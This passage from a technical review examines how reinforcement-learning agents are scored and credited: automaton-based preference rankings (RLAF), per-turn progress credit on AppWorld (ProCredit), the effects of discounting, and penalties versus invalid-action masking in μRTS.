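| Attempt | $N_s$ | $d$ | Score with $w_s=5$, $w_d=1$ | Score with $w_s=10$, $w_d=1$ |
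|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 6 | −6 | −6 |

B and C end on the same square, and their scores differ only because of the automaton's record of the key. With $w_s=5$, B also ranks above A, although A could be the same attempt as B with one more useful step. Opening the door lowers the score because the next target is much further away.

A outranks B only if $w_s$ is more than 8 times $w_d$. To rule out such reversals everywhere on the grid, the developer has to consider the worst case, in which one attempt is a single subgoal ahead but as far as possible from its next target, while the other is right beside its own. This gives the condition

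$$w_s > w_d\,(d_{\max}-d_{\min})$$

The longest Manhattan distance on an 8×8 grid is 14 and an uncompleted subgoal is at least 1 square away, so $w_s$ must be more than 13 times $w_d$. On a 20×20 grid, the largest in RLAF's experiments, the factor is 37. Weights that meet this condition in a small environment can fail to meet it in a larger one. Alinejad and colleagues require only that $w_s$ be much larger than $w_d$ and give no values for either. In continuous environments they use straight-line distance, and the required ratio also depends on the unit of length.

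The rule does not account for how long an attempt took, so two completed attempts tie. It can also count an agent on the wrong side of a wall as close to the key, even if the walk there is long.

Tasks with more than one valid order cause another problem. In Minecraft Building Bridge, the agent may collect wood and iron in either order, but the pseudocode takes the next subgoal from a single list. If the list puts wood before iron, an agent that collects iron first has completed one subgoal, so its next target is the second item, which is the iron it already has. The published procedure doesn't handle this case, though the code may.

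### Learned values for transitions

Another of RLAF's scores gives each automaton transition a value and adds these values up:

$$\text{score}(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} Q_{\text{dfa}}(q_t,\sigma_t)$$

Here $q_t$ is the automaton's state at step $t$ and $\sigma_t$ is the event it reads. The values come from a "teacher", an agent trained on an easier version of the same task. The teacher learns Q-values, which estimate the discounted reward that will follow an action in a given state. For each automaton transition, RLAF averages the teacher's Q-values over every time an action caused it. For example, the average might be 5 for taking the key, 7 for opening the door and 10 for reaching the goal. Because these values are tied to transitions rather than grid squares, a "student" can use them on a larger map with the same subgoals.

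This method still needs a numerical reward, because the teacher learned from one. The sum is also questionable because, as printed, it includes every step, even those that leave the automaton's state unchanged. A Q-value already covers all the expected future reward, so adding one at every step counts the same reward repeatedly. Suppose a step that leaves the state unchanged has an average value of 6 once the door is open. An agent that walks from the door to the goal in nine steps adds 8 × 6 + 10, or 58, while an agent that wanders for 20 steps without reaching the goal adds 120. Alinejad and colleagues describe each transition as a condition that the agent has satisfied, so they may have meant to count only the steps that complete a subgoal, which would avoid this problem.

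They also combine the two scores by adding $w_q$ times the sum of transition values to the subgoal score. The combined score has no simple threshold for $w_s$, because the sum can grow with the length of the attempt.

### From ranked attempts to a policy

Unlike DPO, RLAF fits a separate reward function $\hat r_\theta$ to the pairs, by minimizing

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{(\tau_p,\tau_n)}\max\big(0,\;m-(\hat R_\theta(\tau_p)-\hat R_\theta(\tau_n))\big)$$

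$$\hat R_\theta(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,\hat r_\theta\big((s_t,q_t),a_t\big)$$

where $\tau_p$ is the preferred attempt, $\tau_n$ the rejected one and $m$ a margin. If $m$ is 1 and the two learned returns are 3 and 2.6, the loss is 0.6. Once the preferred attempt leads by at least 1, the pair stops affecting training, whereas a DPO pair always exerts some pull. Discounting applies to the learned rewards and not to the score, so gamma has no effect on which attempt is preferred.

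The agent then learns a policy from $\hat r_\theta$ with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the grid worlds, it learns with Q-learning, which keeps a table of values for every state and action. In the continuous versions, it learns with TD3, which uses neural networks. The static version of RLAF collects attempts from a random policy and fits the reward function once. The dynamic version repeatedly collects new attempts from the improved policy, ranks them, updates the reward function and retrains the policy until performance is stable. A random policy will rarely get far through a long sequence of subgoals, so the static version probably has few pairs that concern the later ones.

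Most random attempts may also run to the step limit and so have the same length. Adding a constant to every reward then raises both returns in a pair equally, so the loss doesn't change. But the constant matters if reaching the goal ends the attempt. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a task with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. Adding 2 to each reward makes it +1 per step, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal. They found that rewards learned from pairs of equal length performed very badly in grid worlds of this kind unless they corrected for this. RLAF's static version did well in its own experiments, so it may have avoided this failure, perhaps because some attempts ended early.

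### Is the score only ordinal?

Alinejad and colleagues argue that RLAF removes the need to design a reward because the score is used only to rank attempts, so it "need not be calibrated or accurate in magnitude". They are partly right. On the 8×8 grid with $w_d$ set to 1, a $w_s$ of 14 gives the same ranking as 1,000. A developer could also drop the weights, rank attempts by subgoals completed, and use distance only to break ties. That is easier than choosing the size of every bonus and penalty in a hand-written reward.

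But the ratio of the weights does need calibrating up to the threshold, and the developer still has to choose the subgoals, their order, the labelling function and the measure of distance. Each of these choices can reverse a preference. RLAF also takes the automaton as given. *Human Feedback Guided Reinforcement Learning for Unknown Temporal Tasks*, by Smith and Wang, instead infers an automaton from people's preferences between pairs of robot behaviours, because the robots' tasks are hard to specify mathematically.

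A ranking of outcomes can also contain too little information to choose between actions with random results. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing, where losing is worth -10. The gamble is better on average if winning is worth 11, but worse if winning is worth 9. In both cases, winning ranks first, safety second and losing third, so no number of error-free comparisons between these outcomes can determine which action is better.

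Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, reach the same conclusion for random environments in general. RLAF's labels never vary, so unlike human votes they don't indicate how close two attempts are. Its reward function must still assign numbers to the outcomes, and the agent will gamble or play safe depending on those numbers, which the pairs don't determine. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) likewise notes that more than one reward generally fits the same feedback.

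This problem disappears if actions always have the same effect and every attempt starts from the same state. The best policy then produces the top-ranked attempt, so a complete and correct ranking is enough.

### Experiments and baselines

Alinejad and colleagues tested RLAF in six environments, and in continuous versions of the four grid worlds:

| Environment | Setting | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Minecraft Iron Sword Quest | 5×5 grid | Gather wood, stone and iron in order, making a better tool each time |
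| Dungeon Quest | 7×7 grid | Use a key to get a sword from a chest, find a shield, then defeat a dragon |
| Blind Craftsman | 6×6 grid | Alternate between gathering wood and visiting a factory until three tools are made, then go home |
| Minecraft Building Bridge | 8×8 grid | Collect wood and iron in any order, then use the factory |
| Mountain Car Collection | 20 positions, limited energy | Collect three items in order and reach the base station |
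| Warehouse Robotics | State of 12 numbers | Fetch a scanner, scan a zone, return the scanner, collect an item and deliver it |

One baseline learned from a hand-written reward of 3 for each subgoal completed in order, −1 for each one completed out of order and −0.1 per step. The reward for reaching the final goal was 9 if all the subgoals were complete and −3 otherwise. A second baseline used a reward of 1 for each subgoal transition and −0.1 for other steps. A third used a reward machine, the method of Toro Icarte and colleagues, in which the automaton produces the rewards. The last, LPOPL, derives rewards from a task description in temporal logic.

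With the subgoal score, the dynamic version learned most efficiently in two of the four grid worlds after enough training. In the other two, both versions were competitive with the baselines and often ahead of them. Both versions beat every baseline in the mountain and warehouse environments. On larger grids, students that used a teacher's transition values learned faster than those that did not. Some of these students also used the teacher's values directly in their Q-learning updates, so their advantage didn't come only from better preference pairs.

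These results are hard to assess because the paper reports only learning curves, not a table of success rates. The curves show reward, but the paper doesn't specify which one. If each method's curve shows the reward it trained on, the curves aren't comparable. If they all show the hand-written reward, then one baseline trained directly on that reward and still did worse than RLAF, which would suggest that RLAF's learned reward is easier to learn from.

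The descriptions of the baselines also raise doubts. The reward machine gets 1 point per subgoal according to the main text, but 5 per subgoal plus 10 for finishing according to the appendix. LPOPL is supposed to add a bonus as the agent gets closer to completing the task, but the printed formula has the wrong sign. It sets an automaton state's potential to the number of transitions still needed, and rewards increases in potential. Taking the key would reduce that number from 3 to 2 and so lower the agent's reward by about a point. If the code matches the formula, LPOPL penalized progress during training.

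### Does the score track completion?

Alinejad and colleagues checked the scores on 200 attempts in Dungeon Quest. The combined score correlated at 0.92 with the number of subgoals completed and at 0.87 with the reward received. The 0.92 is weak evidence because the combined score includes the number of subgoals completed, so the two should agree almost by construction when $w_s$ is large.

In a more informative test, Alinejad and colleagues scored 200 partial attempts using only the sum of transition values, and let an agent continue 50 times from the point where each attempt stopped. The score correlated at 0.84 with the share of continuations that completed the task. Success averaged 94% after attempts that scored above the median and 73% after those below it. This supports the claim that higher-scoring attempts leave the agent in a better position. However, a plain count of subgoals might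 predict success equally well, and they didn't report that comparison. They ran both tests only in Dungeon Quest, where the subgoals have a strict order.

### The near-optimality theorem

The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the trained policy $\hat\pi$ is close to the best possible one. With probability at least $1-\zeta$,

$$V_{R^*}(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\max_{\pi}V_{R^*}(\pi)-\varepsilon$$

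where $R^*$ is the true objective, $V_{R^*}$ is a policy's average return under it, and $\varepsilon$ is an error term. The environment must have finitely many states and actions, so the theorem doesn't cover the experiments with TD3. It also assumes the following:

- **Consistent preferences.** Whenever the automaton's ranking places one attempt above another, the first has a higher $R^*$ by at least a fixed amount $\delta_0$.
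- **Sufficient expressivity.** The reward function can represent the same order as $R^*$.
- **Accurate training.** The learned return is within $\varepsilon_r$ of $R^*$ for most attempts.
- **Persistent exploration.** The agent uses tabular Q-learning and tries every action in every state infinitely often.

In the proof, Q-learning finds the best policy for the learned return, and if the learned return is close to $R^*$, no other policy can be much better under $R^*$. The total error is $\varepsilon=\varepsilon_r+\varepsilon_t$, where $\varepsilon_t$ covers any remaining mismatch, including attempts on which the learned return is badly wrong. The proof does not bound $\varepsilon_t$, which matters because the agent looks for attempts with high learned returns, and some of those returns may be high only because the reward function overestimates them.

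The accuracy assumption also conflicts with the claim that the score is only ordinal. Doubling $R^*$ would leave every pair unchanged, so even unlimited pairs can't determine its size. Skalse and colleagues prove this for error-free comparisons in general. Uniform rescaling wouldn't affect the best policy, but uneven changes could, as in the gamble between 11 and −10. The theorem therefore has to assume numerical closeness to $R^*$, because more training on pairs can't guarantee it.

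The consistency assumption is even more restrictive. Suppose the developer cares only about whether the agent completes the key task. Then every failed attempt, including B and C, has an $R^*$ of 0. But the score ranks B above C, so the assumption requires B to have a strictly higher $R^*$. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to plain task success whenever the score ranks one failure above another, and ranking failures is the main reason to use such a score. The developer could make the preferences consistent by defining $R^*$ as the score itself, but then the theorem would guarantee only a good score.

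The assumption can also fail because the automaton omits a requirement. In the office example, the agent must deliver the coffee without stepping on and breaking any decorations. If the automaton includes only the coffee and the office, an agent that breaks a decoration and delivers the coffee outranks one that avoids the decorations but stops one square short of the office. More pairs and better training would make the agent follow this ranking more closely, and the theorem does not bound how poorly the resulting policy could perform under $R^*$.

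## ProCredit on AppWorld: testing progress and discounting separately

RLAF requires a developer to write down each task's subgoals. Some environments already have something similar in the automatic checks that decide whether the agent succeeded at each task. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) runs these checks after every turn and measures progress by the share that pass. It uses group-relative training, not preference pairs, but its experiments vary two choices that also matter for pairs: whether to count partial progress in an attempt's score, and whether to discount later rewards. Counting progress in an attempt's overall score brought no consistent gain, and discounting lowered success at all three model sizes.

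### Group-relative training

In group-relative training, or GRPO, the agent attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Attempt $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where $R_i$ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A larger advantage has a larger effect, so the size of the scores matters as well as their order.

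If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, then when every attempt in a group fails, all their advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. When some attempts succeed, a failed attempt that did half the work gets the same negative advantage as one that did none. All the turns in an attempt also share one advantage, even those that only looked something up.

### Acceptance checks as a measure of progress

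AppWorld simulates everyday apps such as Gmail, Spotify and Venmo, with data for about 100 invented users. According to *ProST* (2025), it has 750 tasks in 250 scenarios, and a task takes an average of 9.8 app calls. The agent writes Python code that calls the apps, then reads the output or the error message. Each task has executable checks on the final state of the apps and on the agent's answer, and the agent succeeds only if all the checks pass.

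Developers already use the share of checks passed as a training reward. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), an attempt that passes three of four checks earns 0.75 in training but counts as a failure in evaluation. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same arrangement. Both run the checks only at the end of an attempt, whereas ProCredit also runs them after each turn. If a task has $K$ checks, progress in state $s$ is

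$$\Phi(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{m=1}^{K} C_m(s)$$

where $C_m(s)$ is 1 if check $m$ passes and 0 otherwise. A turn that only reads data leaves progress unchanged, and a turn that breaks something the agent had already done correctly lowers it.

Ma and colleagues count only the checks that fail at the start, so progress always begins at zero. It therefore may not reflect damage the agent causes. Suppose a task requires the agent to leave an unrelated alarm alone. That check passes before the agent does anything, so it isn't part of $\Phi$. An agent that makes every requested change but also deletes the alarm would fail the task with a progress of 1.

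### Three attempts at the alarm task

The score of an attempt is

$$S = R + c\,(\Phi_T - \Phi_0)$$

where $R$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $\Phi_0$ and $\Phi_T$ are the initial and final progress, and $c$ sets the value of progress. Ma and colleagues set $c$ to 0.5.

In their example, the agent must move a wake-up alarm to 06:00 and turn off two other alarms, Gym and Work. Each of the three changes has its own check. In attempt A, the agent reads the list of alarms and declares the task complete. In attempt B, it reads the list, changes the time and turns off Gym, but declares the task complete while Work is still on. In attempt C, it makes all three changes.

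| Attempt | Final progress | Score | Advantage from success alone | Advantage from the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.78 |
| B | 2/3 | 0.333 | −0.58 | −0.35 |
| C | 1 | 1.5 | 1.15 | 1.13 |

B's score is $0.5 \times 2/3$, or 0.333, and C's is $1 + 0.5$, or 1.5. Training with this score discourages B less than A, whereas training on success alone would discourage them equally.

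If the group contained only A and B, success alone would give both an advantage of zero. The score would give them −0.71 and 0.71, the same advantages that one failure and one success would get in a group of two. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap, and $c$ cancels out. So in a group of failures, or in a preference pair, a lead of one check can have as much influence as a success.

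ProCredit also gives each turn its own credit. The reward for turn $t$ is the change in progress, $r_t = c(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$, and the undiscounted return from that turn on is

$$G_t = R + c\,(\Phi_T - \Phi_{t-1})$$

This is the outcome plus the progress the attempt has yet to make. The method subtracts the average return over all turns of all attempts at the task, which is 0.667 here, and adds the result to the attempt's advantage. Both of A's turns end up with −1.44. The other two attempts get the following totals:

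| Turn | Action in B | Total | Action in C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the list | −0.69 | Read the list | 1.96 |
| 2 | Set the alarm to 06:00 | −0.69 | Set the alarm to 06:00 | 1.96 |
| 3 | Turn off Gym | −0.85 | Turn off Gym | 1.80 |
| 4 | Declare completion | −1.02 | Turn off Work | 1.63 |
| 5 | – | – | Declare completion | 1.46 |

Each turn that passes a check gets 0.167 more credit than the turn after it. B's premature declaration therefore gets less credit than its useful turns. But in C, reading the list gets more credit than turning off Work, because $G_t$ counts everything that follows a turn as well as what the turn achieved. Over many attempts, though, a pointless opening query gains no advantage, because an attempt that skipped it and then went equally well would get the same return from its first turn.

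### Why every success outranks every failure

A successful attempt passes all the checks, so its final progress is 1 and its score is $1 + c(1-\Phi_0)$. A failed attempt has $R = 0$ and final progress of at most 1, so its score is at most $c(1-\Phi_0)$. Attempts at the same task share $\Phi_0$, so the successful attempt scores at least 1 higher than the failed one, whatever the value of $c$.

This guarantee is stronger than those of the earlier rules. TCPO's undiscounted rule depends on a suitable step limit, and RLAF's weights have to be adjusted to the size of the grid. ProCredit's score has no penalty that grows with the number of steps, and partial progress adds at most $c$, which a success also receives in full.

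With $c$ at 0.5 and no discounting, a similar guarantee holds for single turns. Every turn in a successful attempt has a return of at least 1, compared with at most 0.5 in a failed attempt. Discounting removes this guarantee. With gamma at 0.95, the first turn of the failed attempt B has a return of 0.31. If a successful attempt takes 40 turns and passes its three checks just before the end, its first turn has a return of 0.21. The attempt-level advantage would normally outweigh this reversal, since ProCredit never discounts the score $S$.

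### Potential-based shaping

Developers have long known that extra rewards for progress can mislead an agent. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, recalls a simulated cyclist that earned a reward for moving towards its goal but paid no penalty for moving away, and learned to ride in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. A developer chooses a function $\Phi$, called a potential, that assigns a value to each state, and adds a reward of

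$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. This leaves the best policy unchanged. Any other added reward may change it, unless the developer knows more about the environment.

ProCredit's turn rewards have this form when gamma is 1, with $c\Phi$ as the potential. An agent that turns Gym off and then back on gains 0.167 and then loses it, so it can't accumulate reward by repeating the change.

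The result needs care when attempts end. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the shaping rewards over an attempt of $N$ steps. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

$$\gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent's actions affect the final potential but not the starting potential. In Grześ's example, one end state has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second, but the shaped reward is higher for the first whenever gamma is above about 0.1. Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever an attempt stops, including at a step limit.

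Ma and colleagues deliberately don't set the final potential to zero, because the score would then reduce to $R - c\Phi_0$ and A and B would tie again. They give up the general guarantee to keep the final potential, which separates the failures.

They prove a narrower result instead. If some policy can complete a task with certainty, the policies with the highest expected score are exactly those that always succeed, because only a success reaches the maximum score of 1.5. AppWorld meets this condition because it is deterministic and every task has a reference solution.

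When no policy can succeed every time, a policy that succeeds less often may have the highest expected score. With $\Phi_0 = 0$, the expected score is the probability of success plus $c$ times the expected final progress. Suppose one policy succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise passes no checks, while another succeeds 30% of the time and otherwise passes two of three. With $c$ at 0.5, the first averages 0.60 and the second 0.68, so the second ranks higher even though every success scores higher than every failure. The first would rank higher if $c$ were below about 0.27.

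Even on AppWorld, the result applies only to perfect policies. The trained agents fail at least a fifth of their test tasks, and the proof does not establish which imperfect policies training favours.

### Results at three model sizes

Ma and colleagues trained three Qwen3.5 models (4, 9 and 35 billion parameters) on 90 AppWorld tasks. Each run had 50 training steps, each with 25 tasks and eight attempts per task, for a total of 10,000 attempts. They tested the models on 168 tasks with familiar apps and 417 harder tasks that include unfamiliar apps. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs for the trained agents. "GRPO with final progress" uses ProCredit's score $S$ but gives every turn in an attempt the same credit. RLOO and DAPO are variants of GRPO that reward only success. RLOO compares each attempt with the others in its group, and DAPO resamples when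 a group gives no signal.

| Method | Familiar apps: 4B | 9B | 35B | Unfamiliar apps: 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.8 | 19.5 | 37.3 | 10.7 | 12.6 | 27.8 |
| GRPO | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 46.5 | 60.8 | 66.7 |
| RLOO | 65.9 | 72.7 | 78.5 | 48.3 | 60.1 | 63.1 |
| DAPO | 67.5 | 77.0 | 77.9 | 49.1 | 63.1 | 64.3 |
| GRPO with final progress | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 | 47.8 | 62.2 | 65.1 |
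| ProCredit | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 | 53.0 | 63.9 | 68.1 |

ProCredit has the highest average in every column, but most of the improvement over the base models comes from group-relative training on success alone. ProCredit beats the best success-only method by about 4 points for the smallest model and by 0.2 to 1.4 points for the larger two. Even the 4-point lead is uncertain, because DAPO's runs at that size had a standard deviation of 5.6 points on familiar apps. The lead over plain GRPO at 4B is clearer, at 5 to 6 points with little variation between runs.

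Running the checks after every turn takes time, but apparently not enough to cancel the benefit. After six hours of training, the 4B model completed 70.4% of the development tasks with ProCredit and 62.0% with GRPO. ProCredit also led GRPO by 2 to 4 points on ToolSandbox, a conversational environment with milestones, but that test had only 21 tasks, so each gain amounted to less than one task.

### Final progress or progress at each turn

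Adding final progress to the score did little by itself. Compared with plain GRPO, it raised the average in four of the six columns and lowered it in the other two, by at most 2 points. Adding turn-level credit then raised the average in all six columns, by 1.7 to 6.1 points. Ma and colleagues conclude that progress helps when the training program credits it to the turn where it occurs.

Progress gives some all-failed groups a usable signal. In ProCredit's training data, attempts differed in progress in 54.9% of these groups for the 4B model and 38.6% for the 9B model. The remaining groups contributed nothing. The 9B model would also have had less to gain because larger models fail less often.

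The version that used only final progress could also score failed attempts differently from one another, but it gained little. Late in training, when every attempt in a group failed, its attempts made more progress than GRPO's and about as much as ProCredit's. More progress in failed attempts therefore didn't reliably lead to more completed tasks.

The timing explanation is plausible, but the ablations don't fully establish it. The turn-level term contains the outcome $R$ as well as the remaining progress, so it also widens the gap between successes and failures. Ma and colleagues didn't test a version that adds $R$ a second time without the turn-by-turn progress.

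Another ablation, whose results are harder to explain, credits progress to the same turns but gradually reduces the credit over the words within each turn. In the alarm task, this would lower a word's credit by at most 0.167. Yet success on familiar apps fell from 71.5% to 63.2% at 4B, below plain GRPO. At 35B, the change made almost no difference. If such a small change can lower success by 8 points, the results may depend on details of the training as well as on where progress occurs. Variation between runs, which was 3.7 points at 4B, could account for part of the drop.

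In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) found a much larger benefit from partial scores. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on SWE-Gym, a set of software engineering tasks. The model scored 22% when rewarded for the share of tests passed, but only 4.2% when rewarded for passing the full test suite, barely above the base model's 4%.

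The difference in starting success rates may explain much of the gap, because a partial score can add more when success alone rarely separates the attempts. If every task were equally hard, four attempts by an agent with a 4% success rate would all fail about 85% of the time, compared with about 21% for eight attempts by ProCredit's 4B base model.

The 22% may also not be a success rate. Wang and Ammanabrolu label it as one, but in describing their experiments they write that they report "test suite passing ratios" for SWE-Gym. If the 22% is such a ratio, the agent improved on the same partial score it trained on, and the share of tasks it fully solved could be lower. The test set contained only 25 tasks.

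Partial scores haven't always made hard tasks useful for training either. According to *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), the earlier LOOP method rewarded the share of checks passed on AppWorld but left out the hardest tasks because training on them was harmful.

### The length tax

With discounting, ProCredit's return from turn $t$ becomes

$$G_t^{(\gamma)} = \gamma^{T-t}R + \sum_{u=t}^{T}\gamma^{u-t}r_u$$

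If the agent adds a turn that changes nothing, every reward after it arrives one turn later and is multiplied by gamma once more. Earlier turns therefore lose a share $1-\gamma$ of the discounted value of those rewards, which is 5% when gamma is 0.95. Ma and colleagues call this a length tax. In attempt C, the first turn has a discounted return of 1.27, which falls to 1.20 if the agent reads the list a second time before changing anything. The return would fall by the same amount if the extra turn were a check that prevented a mistake.

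The effect on training was large. The table shows success on familiar apps for ProCredit and GiGPO. GiGPO uses the same progress rewards but compares turns only with others that have passed the same checks.

| Method | Gamma | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProCredit | 0.95 | 68.5% | 68.2% | 65.1% |
| ProCredit | 1 | 71.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% |
| GiGPO | 0.95 | 64.5% | 69.8% | 57.0% |
| GiGPO | 1 | 64.7% | 75.3% | 74.4% |

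Raising gamma from 0.95 to 1, which removes discounting, increased ProCredit's success by about 3, 10 and 13 points across the three models. With discounting, the two larger models did worse under ProCredit than under plain GRPO, so the choice of gamma mattered more than the use of progress.

Ma and colleagues also examined groups in which every attempt succeeded, where only the turn-level credit differs. With gamma at 0.95, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of these groups. Recalculating the credit for the same attempts with gamma at 1 lowered the figure to between 5% and 16%. Chance would give about 12.5% in a group of eight, so undiscounted credit may slightly favour longer attempts at the two smaller sizes. The trained agents' attempts were still about as long as GRPO's.

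Discounted training produced attempts that were 9% shorter than GRPO's at 4B and 20% shorter at 9B. Ma and colleagues broke the results down by task difficulty, which they measured by GRPO's success rate on each task:

| Model | Difficulty | Turns, gamma 1 | Turns, gamma 0.95 | Success, gamma 1 | Success, gamma 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| 4B | Medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8% | 69.0% |
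| 4B | Hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2% | 17.9% |
| 9B | Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| 9B | Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| 9B | Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

The 4B agent completed easy tasks in fewer turns with almost no loss in success. The 9B agent lost nearly 7 points on easy tasks, although Ma and colleagues describe that change as small. The losses were larger on medium tasks, and success on hard tasks fell by half.

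Worse training could have caused both the shorter attempts and the lower success, so these figures alone don't prove that the missing turns caused the failures, but a further experiment makes this more likely. Ma and colleagues discounted only the groups in which every attempt succeeded, where the discount mainly encouraged the agent to finish sooner. Success was still more than 4 points lower than without discounting for the 9B and 35B models, though it barely changed for the 4B model.

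Discounting also breaks the shaping property described earlier, because Ma and colleagues keep the turn reward as $\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}$, without the gamma that Ng and colleagues' formula requires. With gamma at 0.95, turning Gym off and then on again earns a net reward of 0.008, because the loss comes one turn after the gain and is discounted more. This is probably too small to explain a drop of 13 points.

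### When discounting helps

*GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where discounting was useful. An agent built on a 1.7-billion-parameter model had to guess a number between 1 and 50, and learned after each guess whether the answer was higher or lower. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the remaining range each time and needs about six guesses. The agent learned this strategy with gamma at 0.9, but with gamma at 0.999 it ran out of its ten tries in the game shown in the paper.

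The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. In the guessing game, the environment confirms a correct answer immediately, so the agent can't finish too early by mistake. An AppWorld agent has to decide when it is done, and a shorter attempt may leave Work switched on. Discounting suits tasks where extra turns are mostly waste, but it is riskier where they may prevent errors.

Ma and colleagues cite GEM, by Liu and colleagues, and work by Wang and Ammanabrolu as arguing that discounting is incompatible with group-based training over many turns. That description of GEM is incomplete. Liu and colleagues note that GRPO usually treats the whole interaction as one action, which fixes gamma at 1, but they consider this a limitation of GRPO because it removes the incentive to finish quickly. They used a different algorithm partly so that they could discount.

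Wang and Ammanabrolu report that discounting hurt performance, but they used PPO, which is not a group-based method. On short text games, their success rate was 78% with gamma at 1 and 66% with gamma at 0.99, with the other settings equal. They applied the discount to every token (a word or piece of a word), so a reward 100 tokens away kept only 37% of its value. A gamma of 0.99 is much milder when it applies once per turn, as in TCPO. The evidence is also only moderately strong, because it comes from 100 test games and apparently one run per setting.

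### What may not carry over to DPO

None of these experiments used DPO, so any conclusion about preference pairs is an inference. If a developer ranked attempts by ProCredit's score, successes would tie with each other and failures would rank by final progress, whatever the value of $c$. The closest experiment, GRPO with final progress, produced small and inconsistent gains. That is a reason to doubt that such pairs would help an agent that already succeeds fairly often, though they might help a weaker agent more.

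Turn-level credit is harder to transfer to DPO pairs because they need a shared history, as in TCPO. Without one, reading the list in C would be preferred to turning off Work. ProCredit can subtract one average from turns with different histories because its kind of reinforcement learning uses the average only as a reference point.

Discounting could do more damage in DPO than it did in ProCredit, where an extra turn reduces earlier credit by 5%. If a developer builds preference pairs by ranking attempts on discounted success, a successful attempt can be rejected because it took one turn more than another success. Raising gamma from 0.9 to 0.999 wouldn't help, because any value below 1 still ranks the shorter success first. DMPO avoids the problem by applying gamma only inside the loss.

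ProCredit also samples new attempts after each update, so if the agent starts finishing too early and failing, the next groups contain those failures and training can correct the behavior. Pairs that a developer collects once, from an early version of the agent, don't allow this correction.

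## What penalties for invalid actions teach an agent

Penalizing invalid actions often makes an agent take fewer of them, but the agent may not complete more tasks, because it can also avoid penalties by doing nothing useful. On ALFWorld, a penalty for repeated observations has had better results. It leaves the agent's first mistake unpunished.

### Penalties and masking in a strategy game

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) compares penalties with masking, which removes invalid actions from the agent's choices. The agents played μRTS, a simple real-time strategy game on a grid, for up to 200 steps per game. A worker earned 1 point for harvesting a resource and another for returning it to base. To act, the agent had to pick a square that contained one of its units, then choose what the unit should do. Usually only two units were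 available, so a random square was valid 12.5% of the time on a 4×4 map and about 0.35% on a 24×24 map.

Masking changes the scores a model gives actions before it converts them into probabilities. If four actions have equal scores, each has a probability of 25%. When one is invalid, the program replaces its score with a huge negative number, such as −100 million. That action's probability drops to almost zero, and the other three rise to 33% each. Training then has no direct effect on the masked action's score, because its gradient is zero.

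With a penalty, the agent can still choose an invalid action but loses points for it. The table gives the return at the end of training, averaged over four runs. A return of 40 apparently means the agent harvested everything near its base.

| Map | No penalty | Penalty 0.01 | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 1 | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 30.25 | 40.00 | 30.00 | 0.00 | 40.00 |
| 10×10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 40.00 |
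| 16×16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 40.00 |
| 24×24 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 40.00 |

The penalties reduced invalid actions. On the 16×16 map, the agent without a penalty picked an invalid square about 185 times per game. The penalized agents almost never did, but none of them earned more than 1 point. The game lets a unit do nothing, so an agent can avoid invalid actions without harvesting anything.

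The largest penalty had the worst result, or tied for the worst, on every map. Huang and Ontañón suggest that it discouraged exploration. This is plausible because, on the 4×4 map, an agent that picked squares at random would lose about 175 points in a full game and could earn only 40. With a penalty of 0.01, it would lose less than 2 points, and the agent trained with that penalty did as well as the masked one.

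Masking didn't teach the agents the rules. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the return fell to 33.5 on the smallest map and about 17 on the two largest, where the agents picked an invalid square at least 150 times per game. On the three larger maps, the agents trained with masking still earned far more than the penalized agents.

The μRTS agents started by acting at random. A language model starts with some knowledge of kitchens, and its ALFWorld prompt usually lists the admissible commands. The list is like a weak mask, since the model can still write something else. Penalties may therefore do less harm in ALFWorld than in μRTS.

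### Three faults that can count as invalid

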